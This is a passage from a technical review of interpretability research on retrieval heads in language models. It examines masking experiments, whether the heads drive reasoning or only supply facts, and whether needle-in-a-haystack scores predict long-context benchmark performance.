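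### Why a training gain is weaker evidence

Masking a head and measuring the drop in performance shows directly that the model was relying on it. RetMask masks heads only to produce bad answers, and the model then learns from every difference between these and its normal answers. Ma and Okazaki give three examples of the masked model's errors: a description of the company "Chengdu Push Bio-technology" loses the company's name, an answer ignores the required format, and a multiple-choice answer contradicts itself. Training on such pairs could teach a model to follow instructions or stay consistent, and either skill might help with re-ranking.

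The masked models may also differ in how damaged they are. Ma and Okazaki chose how many retrieval heads to mask so that Llama's accuracy on mathematics problems fell noticeably without collapsing. They matched the control masks by number of heads, not by loss of accuracy, so the rejected answers from the retrieval-masked model may have been worse than those from the control models. Greater damage alone can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because one would then expect RetMask to do best on summarisation too.

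They also remeasured the needle scores after training. Scores rose by an average of 0.051 for the 40 heads they had masked and by only 0.001 for the others. This suggests that the training strengthened retrieval heads, but not that the stronger heads caused the improvement in citation. To test that, one could restore those heads' original weights in the trained model and see whether the improvement disappears. One could also check whether training against other masks raises the same heads' scores.

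Summarisation may still depend on retrieval heads even if training against retrieval-masked answers gives it no special benefit. The heads may already work well enough for this task, or the short chat instructions may not teach the model to use them better. The XSum experiment, which tested the heads directly, suggests that they matter for getting facts right, at least in short articles.

### Smaller gains in other models

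RetMask improved Qwen3-8B less, raising its average at 128,000 tokens from 44.73 to 45.62. Citation rose from 12.26 to 14.74 and re-ranking from 15.13 to 17.06. The better of the two control masks on each task scored 13.51 and 16.69 respectively. Summarisation fell slightly, from 43.06 to 42.25. It is unclear whether RetMask beat random masking overall, because the paper gives the random version's average as 45.86 in one table and 45.37 in another, while the seven task scores average 44.89.

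Summarisation scores also depend heavily on the metric. Before training, Qwen3's summaries scored 43.06 with GPT-4o as the judge and 17.50 with ROUGE. A version of RetMask trained on answers without written reasoning raised the ROUGE score to 18.30, whereas the score of the version judged by GPT-4o fell. The two versions had different training data, so the metric may not be the reason, and the results can't be compared directly.

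Ma and Okazaki attribute the differences between models to how widely copying is spread across the heads. Masking the few strong copying heads in Llama-3.1 makes the rejected answers much worse and gives a clear training signal. In Qwen3 and Olmo-3, the unmasked heads can partly compensate for the masked ones.

This is plausible, but four models are very few for establishing a correlation, and one of them fits poorly. In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, where copying is also widely spread, RetMask raised the average across inputs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 in Llama. RetMask's advantage over training with non-retrieval heads masked was 2.4 points in Olmo and only 1.1 in Llama. If concentrated copying made the training signal more specific to retrieval, Llama should have had the larger advantage.

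## Mechanism, shared bottleneck or general damage

Researchers have disabled, restricted or trained against retrieval heads in many ways, and the table below compares the main cases. Unless otherwise noted, each effect is shown as the score with all heads working, then the score after the intervention, with the control's score in brackets.

| Study and model | Rule for choosing heads | Intervention | Control | Task and effect |
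|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Copying score | 50 heads masked | Random heads | GSM8K with chain of thought: 45.1 to 22.1 (34.4) |
| *DeCoRe*, Llama-3-8B | Copying score | 50 heads masked | Random heads, several draws | MuSiQue with text and chain of thought: 69.8 to 47.4 (64.9) |
| Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Copying or insight score | 10 heads zeroed | Random heads, three draws | MuSiQue and citation: sharp drops (under 0.05) |
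| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Attention from question to evidence | 32 heads masked | Needle-scored heads | Needle test: near-total failure (much less harm) |
| *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Llama-3.1-8B | Attention to the evidence at each step | Active heads masked step by step | Fixed-list and random heads | HotpotQA: larger drop in F1 than with either control |
| *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Qwen3-8B | Attention to the next record | 128 heads disabled near the end of a list | Layer-matched random heads | Failures to list the next record: up 60 points (10) |
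| Gema and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | What the head writes toward the answer | Queries of 50 heads replaced with an average | Random heads | MuSiQue: 0.55 to 0.08 (within 0.05 of normal) |
| *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, Llama-3.1-8B-R1 | Gates trained on correct solutions | 60% of heads limited to nearby text | Heads chosen by passkey copying kept instead | Math500: 83.0 to 78.0 (69.0) |
| Ma and Okazaki, Llama-3.1-8B | Copying score | Training against a copy with 40 heads masked | Training against other masks | Re-ranking: 13.7 to 18.2 (11.4) |

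The rows differ in so many ways that comparing their effect sizes means little. But the selected heads mattered more than the control heads in every row, which needs an explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

Besides the mechanism and shared-bottleneck claims, a third possibility is general damage. On this account, masking removes activity that nearly every task depends on, and long or difficult answers degrade most.

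| Observation after masking | Mechanism | Shared bottleneck | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reasoning, with facts from the model's own memory | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| More facts to fetch for one problem | No particular pattern | Accuracy falls faster | Accuracy falls if the answer also gets longer |
| Facts supplied by a route that avoids the masked heads | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy stays low |
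| Typical mistake | Right facts, wrong step | Wrong or missing fact, valid step | Any kind, including broken sentences |

General damage can't fully explain the effects of masking. Masked models often write fluent sentences, and in the experiments of Gema and colleagues they kept their knowledge of well-known facts and could still do short sums. General damage does explain part of the drop on GSM8K, where masking random heads caused roughly half of it. A single experiment can involve a mechanism, a shared bottleneck and general damage, so the useful question is usually how much each contributes.

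### A calculation with four facts

A failure to deliver input may seem too modest to explain a collapse in reasoning, but errors in copying multiply. Take Llama 2's needle scores with 20 heads masked, 94.7 for random heads and 63.6 for retrieval heads, as the percentage chance of copying one fact correctly. Suppose that a problem needs four facts, that each copy succeeds or fails independently, and that the model reasons perfectly whenever it has all four. Its accuracy is then

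$$0.947^4 \approx 0.80 \quad\text{with random heads masked,}\qquad 0.636^4 \approx 0.16 \quad\text{with retrieval heads masked.}$$

Accuracy drops from 80% to 16% and the reasoning itself is untouched.

This illustration doesn't estimate accuracy on any real task. A needle score gives partial credit for incomplete answers, so it isn't a success rate for single facts. Copying a price from a short word problem is also probably easier than finding a sentence among thousands of words. Copying failures also tend to occur on the same prompts. If the model fails at all four copies whenever it fails at one, accuracy falls only from 95% to 64%.

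With independent failures, the loss depends heavily on the number of facts:

| Facts needed | Random heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 64% |
| 2 | 90% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 16% |
| 8 | 65% | 3% |

A researcher could check this pattern by masking the same heads on problems that differ only in how many facts they need. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* uses the same arithmetic to explain why counting gets worse in long texts even when no heads are masked. If the model misses each record with probability $\gamma$, it lists all $N$ of them with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$.

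The calculation shows that a shared bottleneck could explain a large drop in accuracy, but the other explanations can produce the same score. A masked model would also score 16% (0.80 × 0.20) if it copied facts as well as before but combined them correctly only one time in five. A small chance of error at every token of a long answer could lower the score just as much. We therefore can't tell from final accuracy alone which explanation is right.

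### Why necessity doesn't show mechanism

A part of a system can be necessary for a task without doing any of the work that defines the task. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrated this with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Jonas and Kording removed its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games, and found that some transistors were essential to only one game. Those transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two bits, and one game happened to depend on that job in a way that the others didn't. A neuroscientist who found the same effect in a brain might wrongly infer that the region was specialized for that game.

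Masking retrieval heads lowers accuracy on GSM8K, but the drop alone doesn't justify calling them "reasoning heads", because it doesn't show what they compute.

Neuropsychologists have long faced this problem with brain injuries, and they usually respond by looking for dissociations. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. For example, when Gema and colleagues disabled 50 heads, non-literal retrieval collapsed but the model could still do short sums. The weakness of a single dissociation is that the impaired task may simply be harder, so even mild general damage could ruin it and spare the easier one.

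In a double dissociation, a second kind of damage has the opposite effect. After brain surgery, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but couldn't form lasting new memories of events. Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington (1970) described another patient, K.F., who could hold only a digit or two in mind but learned lists of words about normally. Task difficulty can't easily explain both patients, because each task would have to be harder than the other.

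*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) gives an example of this pattern in language models. Disabling the parts that seemed specialised for recalling facts lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the parts specialised for reasoning lowered recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%. Disabling random sets of parts of equal size lowered each by 2%.

Bayram calls his masking result a double dissociation, but he compared retrieval heads with random heads on a single needle test. In Qwen2.5, masking 58 retrieval heads lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.58, while masking 58 random heads left it at 1.00. This shows that the selected heads matter more for this test, but even a single dissociation would require a second task.

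### A crossed test of retrieval and memory

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a proper crossed test in *Cognitive Mirrors*. They split 570 reasoning problems into 3,402 smaller questions and labelled each with one function, such as retrieval, knowledge recall or calculation. They found heads for each function by training a classifier to predict the label from the heads' outputs and measuring how much each head contributed to the prediction. Their "retrieval heads" were therefore not selected by needle-in-a-haystack scores.

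They then suppressed the retrieval heads during questions about remembered facts, and the recall heads during questions about the text. The table shows the share of answers that stayed close to the intact model's.

| Heads suppressed | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
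| Recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, the retrieval heads and the recall heads each mattered for their own kind of question and hardly at all for the other, which is a clear double dissociation. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads changed the answers to recall questions slightly more often than suppressing the recall heads did. A measure of how similar two texts are in meaning reversed that order, so the result for Llama is mixed.

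The experiment separates reading from remembering, but neither is the kind of reasoning at issue here. Testing the mechanism claim would require one group of heads whose loss destroys retrieval but leaves inference from supplied facts intact, and another whose loss does the reverse. That second group may be hard to find by masking heads. When Ma and colleagues suppressed the heads they had identified for calculation, Llama-3.1-8B kept 66.2% of its answers, compared with 83.1% when random heads were suppressed. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing the calculation heads did less harm than suppressing random ones. Calculation may be spread over many heads, or happen largely in the feed-forward layers.

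*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "composition-oriented" heads, which combine information, from "preservation-oriented" heads, which seem to route or maintain it. Reasoning accuracy fell faster when composition-oriented heads were removed first than when preservation-oriented or random heads were. This supports the idea that some heads deliver information and others combine it, but linking that division to retrieval heads would require checking which group the heads found by needle tests belong to.

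Even a perfect double dissociation would leave some doubt about whether retrieval and reasoning depend on separate heads. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, David Plaut (1995) damaged a single artificial network that connected written words to their meanings. Some lesions impaired concrete words more than abstract ones and others did the opposite, though no part of the network was dedicated to either. Removing two groups of heads could likewise have opposite effects on retrieval and reasoning without one group being dedicated to retrieval and the other to reasoning.

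### How masking experiments can mislead

Zeroing a head can disrupt later layers that have adapted to its usual output, which makes the head look more important than it is. A random-head control corrects for this effect only if the random heads' outputs are about as large as the retrieval heads'.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) shows how much an unfamiliar input can reduce accuracy even when no heads are disabled. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to look up a code in a text of 32,000 tokens, nearly all of it neutral filler. With the filler visible, accuracy was between 0.96 and 0.99. Liu then hid the filler from the model's attention but left the code at its original position. This should have made the task easier, but accuracy fell to about 0.5. Liu attributes the drop to long gaps in position that never occur in training.

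Replacing a head's output with an average, called mean ablation, should be gentler than zeroing it, but mathematics problems vary so much in length and content that a sensible average is hard to define. In preliminary tests on mathematics, *Thinking Sparks!* found that the practical versions of mean ablation lowered accuracy from about 60 to about 50 whether they targeted "reasoning" heads or ordinary ones.

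Disabling a head also removes more than the information it reads from the prompt. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how an irrelevant opening such as "Computers are useful" weakens a model's support for the answer "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital. Replacing the outputs of middle-layer heads with those from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 41% to 90% of the lost support. Blocking the same heads from attending to that text recovered almost nothing. A head's output also depends on what earlier layers have computed, so the drop in performance after removing that output overstates how much the head contributes by reading the passage.

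Compensation has the opposite effect, making heads look less important. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one attention layer and found that a later one partly made up for it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found the same thing with individual heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). GPT-2 small has a few heads that supply the right name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers disabled these heads, "backup" heads took over, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%.

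*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* and the counting study found signs of such compensation among retrieval heads too. Compensation can also create a false dissociation. If two tasks normally use the same heads but only one of them has backups, masking the shared heads will impair only the task without backups. Masking more heads at once leaves fewer backups but adds to the general damage.

Floor effects also hide damage, as with Mistral's answer-only scores on GSM8K, and very high scores can do the same. Bayram found that altering a single head left perfect accuracy unchanged, and he warns that the model may have had too large a margin for one head to matter. Both effects make the heads look less important for the task. If that task is the "spared" half of a dissociation, they also make the damage look more selective than it was.

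Poorly matched controls usually exaggerate how special the selected heads are. Matching random heads by layer removes one source of bias, but many heads contribute little to any task. Removing a group of generally important heads would therefore do more harm than removing random ones on almost every task, whether or not the group had a role in retrieval. A stronger control would remove non-retrieval heads chosen so that removing them harms the prediction of ordinary text just as much. None of the studies in the first table appears to include such a control.

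Masking the same number of heads doesn't necessarily cause the same damage. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) masked up to 100 retrieval heads in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One hundred heads is a tenth of the total in the smallest model but about 2% in the largest.

A control can also do too much damage. In the counting study, even disabling layer-matched random heads caused many wrong totals. If some of those random heads also do retrieval, the comparison understates how much the task depends on retrieval.

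### Fetching as part of reasoning

The mechanism claim is strongest for tasks that consist almost entirely of retrieval. The symbolic puzzles of Zhao and colleagues, for example, are chains of dictionary lookups that require no addition or comparison. If retrieval heads do every lookup, little reasoning is left for other components.

Ordinary problems can have the same structure. In *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens*, Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025) hid facts in texts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked questions that required combining them. In one example, the 92-year-old Nancy is 77 years older than Quinn, and the question is how old Quinn is. Models stated the more obvious fact 80% to 90% of the time at every length, but they missed the other fact more often as the text got longer. In one case, the model wrote that it couldn't work out Quinn's age because it didn't know Nancy's.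 The subtraction is trivial, and the hard part is recognizing that Nancy's age is needed and finding it at that moment, which a defender of the mechanism claim can reasonably call reasoning.

One reply is that deciding what to fetch is different from fetching it. A head's query comes from the current token's state, so the information that Nancy's age is needed must already be in that state. The counting study supports this, since changing the state at a listed item usually changed which record the model fetched next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* also found that the model's final state correlated with which heads would copy at the next step (0.93) and two steps ahead (0.92). This is weaker evidence, because a model halfway through copying an identifier will keep copying.

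The reply is incomplete because earlier heads wrote part of that state, and some of them may have been retrieval heads. Comparing a query with thousands of keys to find the best match is also a fairly sophisticated computation.

So the dispute is partly about what "reasoning" means. If it includes making the right lookups in the right order, retrieval heads take part in it, and the masking results are expected. This broad version of the mechanism claim is plausible but adds little to the shared-bottleneck claim. It gives no reason to think that the heads also subtract ages, multiply prices or work out what a question requires, and a drop in accuracy after masking doesn't establish that they do.

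### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to mask the retrieval heads and restate the needed facts beside the question. No one appears to have published this test, but Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues ran a version without masking any heads. Adding the relevant facts after the long text restored 85% of the accuracy that models had without the text. So most of the failures came from models missing facts in the text, but restating the facts didn't fix every failure.

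Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, likewise found that long inputs lowered accuracy even when all the evidence was right before the question. A fair test would therefore compare the masked model with an intact model that gets the same restated facts in the same long text. The drop also depends on the filler. In Liu's tests, about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered a small Qwen model's MMLU score by less than 2 points, while the same amount of blank space lowered it by 23.

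If the masked model's accuracy stayed low, the cause might still be a failure to retrieve the facts. Models seem to use retrieval heads even to copy text from a dozen tokens back, so the restated facts could face the same bottleneck as the originals.

A better way to bypass the heads is to have the model answer from its own memory, as *DeCoRe* in effect did. On MuSiQue without the supporting text, masking retrieval heads did no more harm than masking random heads, although the questions required the same steps to connect the facts as they did with the text. This weakly favours the shared-bottleneck claim, because the intact model's accuracy was so low.

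Ma and colleagues suppressed their retrieval heads throughout a chain of small questions and passed the model's own answers from one question to the next. Accuracy on the later steps, including calculation and inference, fell to zero. They interpret this as evidence that higher functions depend on lower ones. The shared-bottleneck claim predicts this result because the later steps received wrong inputs, and the mechanism claim predicts it because the heads were still off during those steps. Repeating the experiment with correct answers to the retrieval questions would show whether the model could still do the later steps.

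Researchers could also separate fetching from inference by masking the heads only while the model writes fetched numbers, or only while it writes calculated results. In "Nancy is 92, so Quinn is 92 − 77 = 15", the model has to fetch 92 and 77 but calculate 15. Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues find the relevant tokens automatically by comparing the model's predictions with and without the long text. The tokens whose predictions change most are the "retriever" tokens. Using the attention from ten such tokens to pick out useful facts gave an average accuracy of 79 in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 72 for ten random tokens, so the distinction seems real, though not sharp.

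Existing studies have masked heads at particular times, but none appears to have compared masking during fetching steps with masking during inference steps. That comparison is complicated because the model still has to read 92 and 77 from its own text when it writes 15. Blocking the heads' attention to those two numbers as well would show how much of the damage comes from losing the inputs.

A third kind of test leaves the heads running and gives them a wrong fact. A researcher could keep the heads' attention fixed but replace what they read at Nancy's age, so that they pick up 82 instead of 92. If the model then answers that Quinn is 5, it has reasoned validly from a false input. The researcher could then check whether the heads' own outputs point toward 82 or already toward 5. If they point toward 82 and only later layers point toward 5, the heads supplied the number and something else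 did the subtraction.

Kukreja and colleagues did the swap on heads that bring irrelevant words into the answer. The heads' outputs shifted toward the replacement word, which shows that these heads pass on the content they read. However, the experiment didn't require the model to infer anything from that word, and the heads weren't selected by needle score.

The counting study comes closer to testing what follows from a false input. After making a model skip one record, the researchers let it continue without further changes. When the skip worked, Qwen then listed the correct following record in 24 of 24 trials and Gemma in 20 of 21, so both models continued consistently from a position they hadn't reached. But the researchers replaced the whole state at certain tokens rather than the output of retrieval heads, and moving to the next record is a very simple step. The same experiment on a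 problem like Quinn's age, with only the retrieval heads' input changed, would be a much better test of which part of the model does the subtraction.

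## Whether shared heads make needle tests valid measures of long-context reasoning

Needle tests are cheap to run and easy to grade, so it would be convenient if they also measured reasoning over long texts. The research on retrieval heads seems to offer an argument that they do:

1. A model fails needle tests when researchers mask its retrieval heads.
2. The same model gets much worse at multi-hop questions and written arithmetic.
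3. The needle test and the reasoning tasks therefore depend on the same component.
4. A model with a higher needle score is therefore better at long-context reasoning.

The masking experiments support the first three steps, at least for some models and some ways of choosing heads. The fourth doesn't follow, because masking compares a model with the same model after some heads are disabled, while a benchmark compares different models. A shared component makes two scores rise and fall together across models only if the models differ noticeably in that component. Even then, larger differences in other abilities the reasoning task requires can hide the connection.

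### An example with invented models

Suppose four models answer questions that each need two facts. A model fetches each fact with probability $r$, which is also its needle score, and combines two fetched facts correctly with probability $s$. If the two fetches are independent and the model cannot reach the answer any other way, its accuracy is $r^2 s$. Masking the retrieval heads lowers $r$ to 20% in every model.

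| Model | Needle score ($r$) | Combines facts correctly ($s$) | Accuracy, all heads working | Accuracy, retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% | 59% | 2% |
| B | 98% | 90% | 86% | 4% |
| C | 97% | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| D | 96% | 80% | 74% | 3% |

Masking the retrieval heads removes about 96% of each model's accuracy, so all four models depend heavily on them. Yet the rank correlation between needle score and accuracy is zero. Someone choosing a model by needle score would pick A, which ranks third in accuracy.

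A fifth hypothetical model, E, combines facts as well as B but fetches each one only 40% of the time. A model with that needle score can answer at most 0.4², or 16%, of the questions, and E answers 14%. Including E raises the rank correlation from 0 to 0.5, although the needle scores still don't help rank the other four models.

A low needle score indicates that a model will be limited on any task that needs the same kind of retrieval. This inference holds only if the model failed the needle test because it couldn't retrieve, and if it can't answer the task's questions from memory. A high score indicates only that this kind of retrieval won't limit the model's performance.

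A correlation between two tests' scores across models does not show that models use the same heads for both tests. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most things, so two tests that rely on entirely different components could still rank models similarly.

### Correlations in HELMET

Yen and colleagues measured such correlations in 2024 for HELMET. They ranked 35 instruction-tuned models on several retrieval tests and on more realistic tasks, all with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The table shows the rank correlations.

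| Retrieval test | Learning from examples | Citation | Re-ranking | Questions on long documents | Summarisation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original needle test | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Needle among similar decoys | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| HELMET's set of lookup tasks | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Questions on retrieved passages | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

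The average correlation of 0.68 may be weaker support for needle tests than it looks, because most of the models scored near 100 or near 0 on the original test. Much of the correlation therefore probably comes from separating models that fail from models that pass, as with model E. Scores for seven of the models at the same length show that a pass guarantees little.

| Model | Original needle test | Questions on retrieved passages | Re-ranking | Citation |
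|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 100.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |

Five models have perfect needle scores, but their re-ranking scores range from 5.9 to 50.0. Qwen2-57B fails the needle test and does very badly on every other task, as expected from the ceiling argument.

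Gemini 1.5 Pro doesn't fit the pattern. Its needle score is as low as Qwen2-57B's, but it has the best re-ranking score in the table. It also scored 91.0 on HELMET's lookup tasks at this length, so it could clearly retrieve. The prompt or the grading may have caused the low needle score. A failed needle test is a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't establish that the model can't retrieve.

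### RULER and NoLiMa

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in 17 models advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens. Its 13 tasks include needle tests with decoys or several needles, chains of variable assignments, word counts and questions about passages. The models were nearly perfect on the plain needle test. Hsieh and colleagues counted a RULER average as satisfactory if it beat Llama 2 7B's 85.6 at 4,000 tokens, and only half of the models met that standard at 32,000. Llama 3.1 70B's average fell from 96.5 at 4,000 tokens to 66.6 at 128,000.

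RULER shows that a plain needle test is too easy, but several of its own tasks also test retrieval, so a low average score doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning. NoLiMa provides a cleaner comparison because it can vary the question while keeping the same kind of text. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5 when the question shared wording with the needle, 56.2 when the model had to infer one connection, and 25.9 when it had to infer two.

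An ordinary needle question also names the thing to look for, which reasoning tasks often don't. Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues measured the effect of this difference with their puzzles about people's ages. At up to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 59% of questions that asked directly for the second fact it would need, such as Nancy's age. It correctly answered only 14% when it had to work out that it needed that fact, although both kinds of question depend on finding the same sentence.

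### Results from 2026

Developers have replaced nearly all the models in those comparisons, but later results show the same gap. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small open models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a RULER task in which one paragraph among many answers the question. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored almost the same on QA-1 (77.0 and 75.4), but they scored 17.2 and 4.0 on NoLiMa.

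The two scores can also move in opposite directions within a single model. Ms-PoE, which changes how a model encodes position, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on NoLiMa from 28.5 to 32.9 but lowered its average on QA-1 from 79.6 to 77.2.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, tested several models that were at or near the frontier in the first half of 2026. Each input was a list of random letter strings, about 128,000 tokens long. In the simplest task, which is close to a needle test, the model had to find five neighbouring strings that fit given letter patterns. In a harder task, it had to find five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order. Jain and Velingker then added near misses, such as runs with two strings swapped.

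| Task | Opus 4.6, high reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find strings that fit the patterns | 87 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Find all such sequences, with near misses | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Find an alphabetical run | 97 | 62 | 2 | 43 |
| Same, with scattered near misses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Same, with near misses next to the target | 98 | 70 | 5 | 64 |

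(All of Opus's misses on the simplest task were refusals, so 87 understates what it can do.)

The two GPT-5.4 columns are the most useful for the question about shared heads. Turning reasoning off left the score on the simplest task at about 95 but lowered the score on alphabetical runs from 62 to 2. If that setting changes only how much the model writes before it answers, the attention heads are the same in both columns. A model can then have the same heads and the same simple retrieval score but very different results on a harder task.

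The low scores can improve. Most failures occurred because models ran out of the 16,000 tokens allowed for the answer. When the limit was raised to 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on plain alphabetical runs rose to 92, although its scores on the harder variants stayed lower. Developers have since released stronger models.

### The case for harder retrieval tests

A defender of synthetic tests could accept all this and argue that the original needle test is too easy. Jain and Velingker's results partly support that argument. When a model gave a wrong sequence, even its first word was wrong, so it had failed to locate the target rather than to copy it. Placing the near misses next to the target also restored accuracy, although the model still had to tell them apart. The main difficulty was searching a long text for something that no single word identifies. A harder retrieval test could measure this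 kind of search, which much long-context work probably requires.

HELMET's correlations support the same conclusion. Across 35 models, scores on the original needle test had a rank correlation of 0.63 with scores on a set of questions about long books. The correlation was 0.81 for the version with decoys and 0.88 for HotpotQA, which uses real passages. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.37 to 0.80 for the original test and 0.65 to 0.90 for the version with decoys. These intervals overlap, but the comparison is more reliable than the overlap implies because both tests ranked the same models. However, models from the same family resemble each other, so the 35 models provide less information than 35 independent cases would.

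It's less clear why the harder tests predict better. They may require more of the abilities that realistic tasks need, or they may only spread out the models' scores. A test on which most models score 100 or 0 can't rank them finely, whatever ability it measures, so the original test's lower correlation doesn't prove that copying and reasoning are unrelated abilities.

Some test designers have tried to separate finding the evidence from using it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that models must cite the needle as well as answer, in texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. A wrong answer with the right citation suggests that the model failed after retrieval, while a wrong citation suggests that it never found the evidence. Researchers can make this distinction without knowing anything about the model's heads.

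### Using head overlap to choose training data

Head-level evidence may be more useful during training than for comparing finished models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could help developers design synthetic data. In their work, fine-tuned models tended to do better on some tasks when their head scores resembled those of a model trained on real data. A developer with ten candidate datasets could train briefly on each and drop those that strengthen different heads than real data does.

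Comparing heads this way requires a model trained on at least some real data. It also works only among versions of one base model, because head positions don't correspond between model families. A strong correlation between head overlap and accuracy would therefore help to choose training data for Llama, but it wouldn't show that needle scores can rank Llama against Qwen.

### What head-level evidence would have to add

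To support a needle test as a measure of reasoning, researchers would need to show that models differ in how well their retrieval heads work, and that these differences predict reasoning scores. Measuring the heads would also have to improve on predictions made from needle scores alone, because otherwise it adds nothing to running the test.

A partial correlation measures this. Let $r_{ht}$ be the correlation across models between a head measure and the task, $r_{nt}$ the correlation between needle score and task, and $r_{hn}$ the correlation between head measure and needle score. The correlation that remains after allowing for the needle score is

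$$r_{ht\cdot n} = \frac{r_{ht} - r_{hn}\,r_{nt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{hn}^2)(1-r_{nt}^2)}}$$

Suppose the needle score correlates 0.68 with the task and the head measure correlates 0.70. If the two measures correlate 0.95 with each other, they contain mostly the same information, and the head measure's partial correlation with the task, controlling for the needle score, is only 0.24. If they correlate just 0.40, the partial correlation is 0.64, and the head measure adds a lot of information beyond the needle score.

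Choosing the head measure is harder than doing the calculation. A simple count of retrieval heads depends on the threshold and could rank models in the wrong order, as it would among the small models that Tokui and colleagues trained. A better measure might be how strongly a model's best heads attend to evidence that shares no wording with the question. Researchers would have to choose the measure before seeing the task scores and compute it on texts from outside the benchmark.

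They would also need each model's score on a short version of the same task. A model that can't answer a multi-hop question about two paragraphs will also fail on a whole book, but not because of the length. Without the short-task score, they couldn't tell whether a head measure predicts long-context results only because stronger models have both better retrieval heads and better reasoning.

Such a study would need about 30 models to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and about 85 to detect one of 0.3, or more if many come from the same families. All of them would need open weights, because researchers can't read the attention of closed models such as GPT-5.4.

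One result hints that measuring heads might detect changes that an easy retrieval test misses. When Ma and Okazaki trained Llama-3.1-8B against a version of itself with some heads masked, those heads' retrieval scores and the model's re-ranking both improved, while its accuracy on planted facts was already too close to the maximum to change much. But this is only one model before and after training, and the stronger heads may not have caused the better re-ranking.
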